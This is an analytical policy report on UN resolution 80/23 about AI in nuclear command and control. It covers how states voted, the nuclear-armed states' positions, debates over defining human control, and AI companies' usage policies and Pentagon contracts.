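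Many of these countries belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 states outside the great powers' alliances. Mexico's delegate said that the movement had raised the risks of AI in nuclear command before, but its members did not vote as a bloc. India, North Korea and Pakistan are members and have nuclear weapons, while Bhutan, Fiji and Mongolia abstained. Fiji and Mongolia did so even though they are parties to the TPNW, the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

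### The umbrella states

The European Union's votes are the best evidence of what drove the abstentions. Its 27 members have a common foreign policy and face broadly the same risks from a nuclear war, but in committee they split exactly by NATO membership. The four members outside NATO (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta) voted yes. France voted no, and the other 22 abstained. This suggests that the abstentions had more to do with the alliance than with the wording, since it is hard to find an objection to the wording that only the NATO members would share.

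Geography explains much less of the vote. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Norway, Poland, Ukraine, Georgia and Mongolia all border Russia and abstained, as did Japan and South Korea, which are within range of North Korean missiles. These abstentions count against the Observer Research Foundation article's suggestion that the vote reflects how countries close to nuclear-armed states see the danger.

Of the 31 states under the American nuclear umbrella that abstained, only Japan appears on Reaching Critical Will's list of governments that explained their votes on the draft. Japan called the topic important but said that it had weighed AI's risks against its opportunities and saw a need for balance. It offered to continue the discussion with Mexico in a "realistic and pragmatic" way. The draft's preamble does mention opportunities, but only for verifying disarmament and related purposes, and it does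 not suggest that AI could help an early-warning crew recognise a false alarm.

Japan's objection is reasonable, since better warning could lower the risk of war. But it does not seem to have been decisive by itself, because Australia and Switzerland made nearly the same criticism and voted yes. The likelier explanation for the other 30 is that the United States, Britain and France opposed the text, and allies that depend on their weapons did not want to join a public demand about how to run them. No government in the group has said this, and the vote cannot prove it.

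Australia voted for the resolution even though it relies on American nuclear protection. Its delegate said that the resolution sent an important signal about human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that other countries still expect openness about nuclear doctrine. Australia also welcomed the text's support for commitments that China, France, Britain and the United States had already made. It added that the nuclear-weapon states are ultimately responsible for these risks and must take part in any further talks.

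The abstainers also differed in their votes on single paragraphs. Belgium, Canada and Japan voted to put the subject on the Assembly's next agenda, then abstained on the resolution as a whole. These umbrella states were willing to keep discussing AI in nuclear command even though they would not endorse this text. South Korea, by contrast, voted against the preamble paragraph on AI's technical faults, alongside Russia and the three Western nuclear powers, and abstained on the rest.

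### What the nuclear subject costs in votes

On the same day, the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, on AI in the military domain generally, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations account. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. The table compares the two AI resolutions with two others on nuclear weapons from the same session.

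| Resolution | Yes | No | Abstentions | Yes votes as a share of all 193 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command and control (80/23) | 118 | 9 | 44 | 61% |
| Military AI in general (80/58) | 167 | 5 | 5 | 87% |
| Humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons | 135 | 11 | 33 | 70% |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 119 | 45 | 12 | 62% |

The nuclear resolution had 49 fewer supporters than the general one (resolution 80/58). Umbrella states account for most of the difference, since none of them opposed the general resolution or abstained on it. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, spoke for it in committee but abstained on Mexico's nuclear draft. Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan also neither opposed 80/58 nor abstained on it.

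The nuclear subject may not explain the whole gap in support, because the two resolutions call for different things. Resolution 80/58 provides for informal exchanges among governments in Geneva about military AI, including possible rules and next steps. Resolution 80/23 makes demands of particular states and urges them to publish doctrines. A milder nuclear resolution might have won more votes. The nuclear subject also didn't deter every government. Iran and Saudi Arabia supported Mexico's nuclear draft in committee but abstained on the general resolution.

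Mexico's Resolution 80/23 received 118 yes votes, and the resolution supporting the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) received 119. Mexico's text does not ask any country to give up a weapon, yet it gained no more support than one that calls on every country to join a ban. It did draw much less opposition, with 9 no votes compared with 45. The more modest request was enough for some states, including Japan, to abstain after voting against the TPNW resolution, but not enough for them to vote yes.

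### Where the request goes next

Mennesson and Harjani think the resolution's main achievement is making the subject a regular matter for discussion among all states. They also suggest that the nuclear-armed states resisted it because even a non-binding text can create expectations about how they should behave. That is plausible, especially for Britain and France, which had already promised most of what the resolution's first paragraph demands.

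The sponsors left the next steps to existing forums, each of which has a drawback for them. NPT review conferences work by consensus, so any one of the five recognised powers can block a text. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva to which all nine nuclear-armed states belong, also works by consensus. In the same committee debate, Mexico's delegate regretted that the Conference still cannot do its job. No nuclear-armed state is a party to the TPNW, so none can block a text at its meetings, but those meetings also cannot commit any of the governments that run NC3. The General Assembly needs only a majority, but its decisions are not binding.

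Switzerland complained that the resolution says too little about how this follow-up should work. The fourth paragraph does clearly allow any member to bring a new text to the Assembly's 2026 session, and Belgium, Canada and Japan voted for that paragraph in committee. If a later draft said more about how AI could prevent false alarms, those three would be the first abstainers to approach.

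## What do the nuclear-armed states want from an agreement?

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for resolution 80/23, although China, France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States had already endorsed some version of human control elsewhere. These five accept that people should control nuclear weapons, but they disagree with the resolution's supporters about who may define that control, ask for details and check the answers.

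The best evidence of what the nuclear-armed states want is the explanation of vote, a short speech in which a delegate gives a government's reasons for its vote. But a government can offer a respectable reason and keep a stronger one to itself. Where delegates have said little, analysts have to infer what a government wants from its doctrine, forces and votes on other texts.

A policy brief by the European Leadership Network (2025) describes all five recognised nuclear powers as also considering AI for their nuclear operations, because their equipment is ageing and because they want AI's benefits or fear falling behind. These motives make them unlikely to keep AI out of NC3 altogether, and at most they will negotiate over particular uses.

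### The United States: a promise but no regime

The Trump administration has kept the promise that the United States made under Biden in 2022. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on 31 October 2025 on behalf of France, Britain and the United States, repeats the broad formula, which covers early warning and planning as well as launch.

At the same session the United States voted against the separate resolution on military AI in general, after supporting a similar one in 2024. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) quotes the American delegation, which feared a "global governance regime designed to institute centralised control over a critical technology" and over American "warfighters". The delegation also called any attempt to determine the future of AI at the UN a "gross violation of national sovereignty". These objections were to the general resolution,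 so they are only indirect evidence of why the United States opposed the nuclear one.

The United States can consistently promise human control and refuse to discuss with 192 other countries whether it has kept that promise, because accepting a rule is different from letting others interpret it. Under the 2022 formula, American officials decide which actions are "critical", how much involvement by an officer is enough, and what to tell other countries. A UN process could give other governments a say in these decisions.

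The United States objected to where the talks might lead. Its fear of a regime looks exaggerated, since the text provided for three days of informal talks in Geneva, but there is a precedent. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) grew out of conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, after which the General Assembly voted in 2016 to open negotiations. The United States never joined the treaty and is not bound by it, but supporters use the treaty to argue that nuclear weapons are illegitimate.

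*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) links the American votes to Trump's aim of "global dominance" in AI and to the technology industry's dislike of international controls. Klare's inference is plausible, but American opposition went well beyond AI. The United States also cast the only vote against the resolution on the nuclear test ban and forced votes on several texts that the committee usually adopts by consensus.

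American officials would rather deal with China and Russia directly. Their delegate told the committee that the obstacle to disarmament was those two countries' refusal to engage in meaningful arms control, "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements", according to the United Nations transcript. Under Biden, the United States spent about two years getting China to agree to the Lima sentence. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on it at the White House, tells ChinaTalk that the two governments only put the same sentence in their accounts of a meeting, which he would not call an agreement.

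The broad American promise began rather casually. Chris McGuire recalls suggesting in mid-2021 that the United States rule out AI for decisions on nuclear use, and Pentagon officials wondering why anyone would do that. He thinks the sentence "slipped into" the 2022 review almost because they had bigger things to worry about. If he is right, the Pentagon accepted the wording before working out which tools it might exclude, which helps explain why later officials want to interpret it themselves.

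### Why Britain and France voted no

The joint text gives only one reason for opposing Mexico's draft, that the draft neglects AI's benefits, and reaffirms human control in the next sentence.

Britain and France's stated complaint about balance probably doesn't fully explain why they voted no. The complaint did not stop Australia and Switzerland from voting yes, and it would justify an abstention rather than a no vote.

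The two countries were not simply following the United States either. Neither joined it in opposing the general resolution on military AI, and France voted to set up a UN expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament, which the United States opposed. Both are willing to discuss military AI at the UN, and France at least is willing to discuss verification there, so their objection seems to be specific to nuclear command.

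The request to publish nuclear doctrines is the most likely obstacle, though this is an inference, since neither government has said so. Both governments deliberately leave it unclear when they would use nuclear weapons, because they think uncertainty makes an adversary more careful. Their forces are also small, and Britain's are entirely on submarines, so information about communications with those submarines is extremely sensitive. Although the request was voluntary, agreeing to it would have invited a follow-up question every year.

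The three governments also resent what they see as unequal treatment. In their joint text, they complain that other disarmament resolutions overlook the "significant and opaque build-up" of one nuclear-weapon state, evidently China, and the nuclear threats made by another, evidently Russia, in a war of aggression. The first complaint is now somewhat weaker. Perry World House notes that President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that France would enlarge its own arsenal and adopt a policy of "forward deterrence" to protect other European states.

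### Russia: everything together, among fewer countries

Russia gave the fullest explanation of any opponent. Besides wanting nuclear-armed states to do most of the talking, its delegate made three points, according to the United Nations transcript, which a machine produced and which may contain small errors:

- Governments should not separate AI in nuclear weapons from the rest of strategic stability, meaning the whole balance of forces that discourages a first strike.
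- The resolution prejudged wider discussions of military AI that are still far from producing results.
- Governments share no definition of AI or of human control, so any promise would be "speculative" and open to different readings.

Russia's last point is a good one, because two countries can both promise human control while one requires an officer to examine the evidence and the other only to press a button. But the third paragraph of the resolution calls for common understandings, which is the work Russia said was missing. The objection makes more sense if Russia wants to settle the definitions in a smaller group.

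"Strategic stability" also covers some old disputes. In a joint statement with China in May 2025, Russia criticised the American Golden Dome programme, weapons in space and "left-of-launch" operations (summarised in Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers*). Left-of-launch operations aim to stop a missile before it takes off, for example by disrupting its launch systems. They are directly relevant to NC3 because a government that expects such an attack has a reason to want a launch order that does not depend on vulnerable people and communication links.

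The evidence for Russia's view of limits on its own command systems is weaker. According to Fakti.bg's summary of the *South China Morning Post* report on the preparations for Shenzhen, Russia was cautious because formal limits could reduce its military freedom of action, but it was still exchanging proposals with the other two. No Russian official has confirmed either claim. The caution would be understandable if Russia still maintains Perimeter, a semi-automated retaliation system with no US equivalent, because even a narrow rule on the launch decision might apply to it.

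Putin seems to have liked the form of the Shenzhen declaration. He told reporters afterwards that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to *US Russia China Sign Symbolic Peace Declaration at Shenzhen Summit* (2026) on the news aggregator Head Topics.

It is unclear whether Russia has ever accepted human control in principle. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* includes Russia among five recognised powers that have affirmed it. But Russia has not joined the 2022 working paper, the REAIM Blueprint or a statement like the one from Lima. Its nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, which is close to a promise of human control, but the doctrine does not mention AI.

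### China: a narrow promise and a small arsenal

China has said since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons. A government that plans only to retaliate can, in theory, wait until the warheads have landed before deciding what to do, so it has little use for a machine that launches within minutes. China therefore gave up almost nothing when it agreed with the United States in Lima in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

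The Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese forces describe China as preparing to launch a counterstrike after it detects incoming missiles but before they arrive. China could consider this retaliation, and therefore consistent with no-first-use. But such a counterstrike would depend on early-warning sensors and quick assessment, which are among the most useful applications of AI, and the Lima sentence does not cover them. This may be why China accepted the narrow wording but not the wide one, though its officials have not said so.

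Independent estimates put the Chinese arsenal at about 600 warheads in 2025, compared with several thousand each for the United States and Russia. China's delegate told the First Committee that the countries with the largest arsenals should make substantial cuts first, and objected to a Japanese draft that counted China among the "three states with the largest nuclear arsenals". An agreement on AI avoids the dispute over which states should cut their arsenals first.

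China's small arsenal also affects what it will disclose. Its delegate said that openness should be voluntary and depend on the size of a country's forces, its policies and its security. The reasoning is that a country with few missiles loses more if an enemy learns where they are or how orders reach them. China opposed the paragraphs on nuclear transparency in Japan's draft. It abstained on Mexico's draft, and Mennesson and Harjani of RSIS, a Singapore research institute, say its reasons were similar to those of the other nuclear powers. China probably abstained in large part because the draft asked states to publish their doctrines, even though that request was also voluntary.

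China's foreign ministry formally assigns AI to its Department of Arms Control, which also handles nuclear weapons and missiles. The Straits Times contrasts this with the United States, where the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for AI. A Chinese negotiator can therefore discuss AI and nuclear weapons together without first settling which ministry is in charge. But the same department also defends China's older positions on whose arsenal should shrink first, and may bring them into talks on AI.

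China's ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026 that military AI could affect strategic stability and increase the risk of miscalculation, and that weapons should remain under human control. China's condition is that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers. It regards many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. Limits on which chips or models a military could buy would raise this concern, and so might a testing standard that only American companies could easily meet, but a rule covering only who may order a launch would not.

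### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

Pakistan is the only one of these four with a documented position on AI in nuclear command. It endorsed the REAIM Blueprint in 2024, including the wide formula. According to Mennesson and Harjani, it abstained on resolution 80/23 because the text overlooked AI risks outside NC3 and did not account for differences in how nuclear-armed states run these systems and what they disclose. These complaints are in tension, since addressing the first would mean broadening the text and addressing the second would mean allowing more for national practice.

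Pakistan also rejects the NPT as "inherently unequal and discriminatory" and does not consider itself bound by recommendations from the treaty's review conferences. It wants disarmament talks held in the Conference on Disarmament, where it would have a veto. In the same session, it spoke in favor of resolutions on regional confidence-building and arms control, which suggests that it would be more interested in an arrangement with India than in a global rule.

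India also abstained. Reaching Critical Will lists it among the governments that explained their votes on Mexico's draft, but the Indian delegate did not discuss the draft in the speech of 30 October. The rest of the speech suggests what India would want. The delegate called India a "responsible nuclear weapons state", cited its no-first-use policy, and supported disarmament only through a universal, non-discriminatory agreement negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament. An AI text that singled out the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, or left the follow-up to NPT meetings, would offend India for reasons of status alone. India and Pakistan still have a practical reason to talk. In May 2025, Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan in a conflict that escalated within days, so neither side would have much time to investigate a false alarm.

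Israel and North Korea voted against both AI resolutions, and Reaching Critical Will lists no explanation of vote from either country on the nuclear one. Beyond those votes, neither government is known to have taken a public position on AI in nuclear command, unless North Korea's ambiguous 2022 statement about an automatic strike counts as one.

Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it can't easily publish a policy on commanding them. Speaking about other drafts, its delegate insisted that regional security arrangements need the free consent of every state in the region and complained that arms control often ignores the security context, by which Israel chiefly means Iran. North Korea's delegate called its nuclear status "irreversible" and said that no resolution in the committee should question its right to nuclear weapons. An invitation to join talks as a nuclear-armed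 state might appeal to North Korea because it would recognize that status, and other governments would hesitate to issue one for the same reason.

### Five issues compared

The table sets out the nuclear-armed states' positions on five issues: which parts of the system a rule should cover, whether it should be binding, where governments should negotiate, how anyone would verify compliance, and which other disputes each state raises. Entries in italics are inferences from wider policy or from votes on other subjects.

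| State | Coverage | Form | Forum | Verification | Other disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Launch decision and the systems that inform and execute it | Political promise; no UN regime | Direct talks with China and Russia | Favours it for disarmament; opposed the UN expert group over cost | China's build-up; Russia's new weapons |
| Britain and France | Same as the United States | Political promise | *NPT meetings and talks among the five* | France backed the expert group | China's build-up; Russia's threats |
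| Russia | No clear position | *Political at most* | Mainly nuclear-armed states | Only as part of a specific treaty | Missile defence; the whole strategic balance |
| China | Launch decision | Political promise | *Talks with the United States; UN discussions* | Voluntary openness, according to each state's situation | Larger arsenals first; missile defence; technology controls |
| Pakistan | Launch decision and the systems that inform and execute it; wants wider risks considered | Political promise | *Conference on Disarmament* | Wants allowance for different disclosure practices | *India*; unequal status under the NPT |
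| India | No known position | *Universal and non-discriminatory* | *Conference on Disarmament* | No known position | *Status under the NPT* |
| Israel | No known position | No known position | *Regional talks by consent* | No known position | *Iran* |
| North Korea | No known position | No known position | No known position | No known position | *American hostility; its own nuclear status* |

The launch decision is the common ground on what an agreement should cover. Five states have accepted human control over it, and none of the explanations above includes a defence of letting a machine decide. Four of the five also accept human control over the systems that inform and execute the decision, so China and the Western powers differ mainly over early warning, assessment and communications.

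The United States, China and Russia divide differently over systems adjacent to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The United States has made a broad promise about NC3 but shows no interest in limiting missile defence or operations against an enemy's launchers. China and Russia have promised less about NC3 and object strongly to those American programmes. Each side would like an agreement to restrict the other's strengths. A deal on which systems to cover might therefore need a trade, such as a broader Chinese promise on early warning in return for an American promise not to let AI systems attack nuclear command networks on their own. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a red line against such attacks, but neither government has endorsed it.

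The nuclear-armed states differ least over the form an agreement should take. The United States, Britain, France and Russia did not request a treaty on AI in NC3 in their explanations, and China has so far accepted only political commitments. India prefers a universal treaty on eliminating nuclear weapons, but nothing suggests that it wants a separate one on AI.

The choice of forum is harder. Russia wants talks mainly among nuclear-armed states, and the United States wants talks that include China and Russia. These positions are compatible as long as nobody insists on including the other six nuclear-armed states. India and Pakistan would accept neither an NPT meeting nor a rule that the P5 wrote for them. The NPT also looks like a weak forum. Its 2026 review conference ended in May without a final document, although the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles.

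Russia and the United States cast the only two votes in committee against the UN expert group on verifying disarmament, which 167 governments supported, but the two countries had different reasons. The United States objected to the expense and said it shared the goal. Russia refuses to develop verification tools before it knows which treaty they would serve, and said it would renegotiate from scratch anything the group produced without Russian experts. Russia's position would rule out verifying a purely political promise about AI, because there would be no treaty for the tools to serve.

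Disputes over other issues could block any agreement, but governments can set them aside when they want a result. Negotiators reportedly did so with Ukraine and Korea before Shenzhen, though the declaration still did not include AI.

### Why vague wording suits them

If an agreement promises "human control" without defining it, a government can sign before it knows which AI tools it wants to buy. The United States is replacing its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) equipment into the 2030s, and nobody can say which AI tools will prove reliable enough by then. A precise ban, for example on software that ranks response options, might exclude something useful. Vague wording lets later officials decide that a new tool is still compatible with human control.

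Nuclear-armed states also want to protect their secrets. To show that people control an early-warning system, a government might have to reveal how the system works, which could help an enemy deceive or disable it. This concern is genuine, but it also gives an excuse to a government that has no evidence of human control.

Nuclear-armed states also fear handing an advantage to a rival. Trump has warned that broad restraints on AI could benefit China. A government that honoured a precise limit might act more slowly in a crisis than one that cheated, and with little prospect of inspections, it could not be sure that the other side was complying. Vague promises reduce this risk because they commit each state to very little.

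Jiang wants the United States and China to agree on a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because otherwise both could use the same words to justify different amounts of automation. In a crisis, each might assume that the other's officers were checking warnings as thoroughly as its own. Russia cited the same problem of varied interpretations as a reason to vote no, whereas Jiang sees it as grounds for starting talks.

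Justin Key Canfil, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Convergent Flexibility* (2026) that efforts to remove ambiguity from legal texts can make them harder to apply to new technologies. He distinguishes "convergent" flexibility from "divergent" flexibility, which leads to disputes over meaning. The term "human control" seems convergent when applied to the launch decision, because governments can easily agree that a person must give the order. It seems divergent when applied to decision support, because they can disagree about whether a commander who has ten seconds to approve a machine's assessment is in control.

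### Waiting too long, and the case for acting early

Canfil has also studied why governments put off rules on new weapons. Perry World House cites his article "The Opacity Trap: Why States Wait to Govern Emerging Technologies" (2026) when discussing governments' wish to stay flexible while a technology is young. His working paper *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019, revised May 2026) makes a closely related argument and asks why arms control usually covers weapons that at least one side already has.

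Canfil argues that secrecy discourages countries from agreeing to limit a military technology early. A country that is ahead hides its work so that others cannot copy it, but secrecy also makes it hard for each side to judge the other's progress. The leader sees no need for a limit while it thinks it is comfortably ahead. By the time it discovers that a rival has caught up, the technology is usually in use or close to it, and a limit would mean giving up something both sides now have. Canfil expresses this argument in a mathematical model and tests it on weather weapons, deep-sea launch systems, and data on early agreements since 1850. He finds that early control appeals only to unusually far-sighted governments that have reason to expect their lead to be short.

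The argument fits AI in NC3 quite well. Companies publish a good deal about their models, so the United States and China can compare them, but neither can easily see how far the other's military has put similar models into early warning or planning. On Canfil's reasoning, the United States should become more interested in limits if it expects China to catch up soon. In his warning, Trump instead treats Chinese competition as a reason to avoid restraints, as a leading country would just before it fell into the trap. But a government that simply dislikes limits could give the same warning, and the secrecy in Canfil's theory makes it hard for outsiders to tell which motive is at work.

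Perry World House is more hopeful about early agreements. It accepts that AI changes quickly and that governments want flexibility, but argues that the important factor is how fast militaries can absorb the technology. They have to fit each tool into training, doctrine and routine, which takes years. An agreement made now would therefore apply while militaries were still deciding how to use these tools, and would not be obsolete within months.

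The history of the 2022 promise supports this. Britain, France and the United States wrote it a few months before ChatGPT made large language models famous. More than three years later, after several generations of models and a change of president in Washington, they repeated it almost unchanged. A rule about what people must do can survive a change of software, though this one also survived because it was vague enough that using new tools did not clearly break it.

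Nuclear-armed states are probably adopting AI faster in some systems than in others. The networks that carry launch orders change slowly, since every replacement has to work under attack and must never send a false order. Intelligence software changes faster, and American analysts already rely on machine learning to process satellite images. A rule on launch orders could be precise today and stay relevant for decades, while one on intelligence tools would need regular revision.

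Slow adoption resolves the worry that rules will go out of date, but it does much less to address secrecy or the fear that a rival will cheat. It can even encourage delay, because a government that expects the technology to arrive slowly may conclude that it has time to wait. Canfil's theory suggests that waiting would be a mistake because rivals can use the same years to catch up in secret.

The case for waiting to ban machines from ordering a nuclear strike is weak. A precise ban would not require the United States, Britain or France to give up anything they have said they want, and China already accepts the principle. If the reports are right, Russia's reluctance to accept limits on its command systems is a more likely obstacle to the three-power version that negotiators reportedly discussed before Shenzhen. The pace of AI is not preventing that agreement.

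## What limits do AI developers set on nuclear uses?

Private companies may supply much of the AI in future warning or planning tools, and their own rules could restrict nuclear uses long before a treaty does. So far those rules barely cover nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). OpenAI and Anthropic forbid ordinary customers to use their models for nuclear weapons, but both can make exceptions for governments. Neither mentions nuclear command in its main published statements about its dealings with the Pentagon. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to supply the same military networks on mostly secret terms.

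### Keeping users from building a bomb

The nuclear safeguards that AI developers advertise are usually meant to stop people from learning how to build a weapon. The best-known example is a classifier, a program that flags dangerous conversations with a model. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American warheads, and announced it in August 2025. The classifier has to distinguish a student's question about reactors or medical isotopes from a request for help with a weapon design. Anthropic said that it sorted 96% of conversations correctly in preliminary tests. A company would struggle to recognize dangerous questions without the agency's help, because much of the knowledge that makes them dangerous is secret.

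A filter of this kind would not restrict the use of AI in early warning. It would not flag an officer's request to reconcile a radar track with an infrared detection, because the officer is not asking how to build a weapon. Likewise, a ban on AI in launch decisions would not stop a terrorist from using a model to look for a bomb design. The two subjects are easy to confuse, partly because the companies cover both in the same few lines of their usage policies.

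### What the public policies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the strictest wording. Under the version online in late November 2026, customers may not design or produce nuclear weapons, or "operate, test, deploy, or plan the deployment of" them or their delivery mechanisms. A separate line bans work on software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". Read literally, these words would bar the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, for planning nuclear war or carrying out a strike. They apply less clearly to early warning, since a satellite that watches for missiles is not itself a weapon.

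But the same policy lets Anthropic "tailor use restrictions" by contract to a government customer's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page dated 16 March, says the same. The policy therefore doesn't reliably show what the Pentagon may do with Claude.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) contain the same words, so the ban was already in force when the company made its classified deal with the Pentagon in February 2026. The new edition requires OpenAI's approval for any national security use, and human review before a customer automates high-stakes national security actions.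 OpenAI can exempt partners from some of the rules case by case.

The new policy refers to a longer document, the Principles for National Security Partnerships, which has no date but was online by July 2026. In it, OpenAI rules out the use of force "without appropriate human judgment and accountability". This standard lets people decide in advance what type of target a system can attack, where and for how long, without requiring "a human decision on every discrete system action". Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", though they call for closer scrutiny. The document does not mention nuclear weapons.

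Its most relevant passage for NC3 is about advice. OpenAI wants human judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and warns that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the capacity to check it. This describes automation bias, which few governments have discussed as explicitly. If OpenAI applied this standard to a nuclear alert, it would have to ask whether a President with a few minutes and a machine-written assessment was exercising meaningful judgment. Outsiders may never learn its answer, because OpenAI expects its decisions on particular projects to build up into a kind of case law but promises to share that only inside the company.

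Five other companies matter here, and the public record on them is thinner:

- Google pledged in 2018 not to build weapons, and removed the pledge from its AI principles in February 2025.
- Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama, its family of downloadable models, bars military uses and "nuclear industries or applications". In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. Anyone can run a downloaded model without Meta's servers, so the company has little means of seeing what a military does with its copy.
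- xAI's acceptable use policy, as published in 2025, barred customers from developing weapons of mass destruction. That again concerns building weapons, not commanding them.
- Microsoft said in 2018 that it would keep supplying the American military with its best technology and would join the public debate about how the military uses it.
- Palantir, which builds the platform through which Claude reached classified networks, has long argued that elected governments, not engineers in Silicon Valley, should make such decisions.

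Coverage of the 2026 contracts has not mentioned a position on NC3 from any of the five, but an unpublished agreement could contain one.

One possible reason for this silence is that AI developers and nuclear policymakers hardly know each other. *Two Black Boxes*, Murphy's post for the Institute for Security and Technology, urges the two groups to build "shared literacy". Another possible reason is commercial, since a company that named nuclear command in a public ban would invite questions about what it had already been asked to do there.

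### Models at the weapons laboratories

AI developers already work with the laboratories that design American nuclear warheads. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear parts, and Sandia engineers most of the rest. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from all three laboratories. Its stated purposes included reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. In July 2025, Lawrence Livermore made Anthropic's Claude available to its entire staff of about 10,000. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later claimed that the company had been the first to deploy its models at the national laboratories.

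This is weak evidence about NC3, because the laboratories develop and certify warheads while the military runs the warning and command networks. Much of the laboratories' research is also unrelated to weapons, and they don't publish what their staff ask the models. The evidence does help show how far the companies' public policies reach, since a ban on designing nuclear weapons did not stop Anthropic or OpenAI from serving the laboratories that design them.

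### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic went further than its competitors by refusing some uses to the Pentagon itself. The resulting dispute led the government to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a procurement measure that excludes a supplier from military contracts. On 26 February, Amodei (2026) set out two limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, which uses the administration's name for the Department of Defense.

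The first limit is on mass surveillance of Americans, which he considers incompatible with democratic values even where current law allows it. It does not affect NC3, whose sensors monitor foreign forces.

The second concerns fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei defines as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He does not object to them in principle and writes that they "may prove critical" to national defence. But he argues that today's models "are simply not reliable enough", and that supplying them would endanger soldiers and civilians. He adds that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but Amodei says the Pentagon did not accept.

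This argument rests on AI being unreliable, so it weakens as models improve, whereas governments' promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons have no expiry date. The argument would become very hard to maintain if a system made fewer mistakes in tests than trained officers do.

The argument also applies to uses that the limit does not cover. If a model is too unreliable to fire a weapon because nobody would catch its mistake, it may also be too unreliable to assess a missile warning, when a person has only minutes to catch a mistake. Amodei does not draw this conclusion. He lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the tasks Claude already does for the military, presumably because a person normally has time to check the output, but there may not be enough time in a nuclear alert.

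The definition also leaves out much ordinary targeting. Peter Asaro, a campaigner against autonomous weapons, gives the example of Lavender and Gospel in Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*. These Israeli systems reportedly generate long lists of targets for a human operator to approve. Asaro thinks this has essentially automated the targeting, even though a person still signs off. A tool that ranked strike options for a President would also fall outside the definition, because a person would still approve the strike.

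It is not entirely certain that Anthropic set only two limits. Fortune (2026) reported on 21 February that the company had also banned the use of its technology for "lethal" or "kinetic" military purposes, which would cover a nuclear strike. But five days later Amodei described only two exceptions and wrote that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". He had good reason to make his demands look modest, but he would also know the contract. His account is the better evidence of what Anthropic was asking for by then.

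### The terms OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI started from similar contracts with the Pentagon. Its digital and AI office, CDAO, announced on 14 July 2025 that each company would receive up to $200 million to develop AI agents for military work. The Intercept, an American investigative outlet, sued for the contract documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting". These categories are broad enough to include decision support for nuclear commanders, but their breadth doesn't establish that anyone planned it.

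The differences appeared when the Pentagon moved the models onto classified networks. In mid-February 2026, only Claude was available there, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok ran on unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The Pentagon wanted an "all lawful uses" clause, which would let it use a model for anything legal, regardless of the developer's own policy. OpenAI accepted one on 27 February.

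OpenAI is also the only one of the three to have published some of its contract wording. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announces three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract wording is more conditional. It bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own if "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and from taking over other high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a person.

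So OpenAI's contract forbids what the government's own rules already forbid. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* identifies this as the main difference from Anthropic, which wanted explicit bans that would hold even if the government argued that a use was legal. OpenAI's clause on high-stakes decisions could still cover more of NC3 than Anthropic's limit does, if the broad American promise of 2022 counts as Department policy. But American officials interpret that promise themselves and could change the policy.

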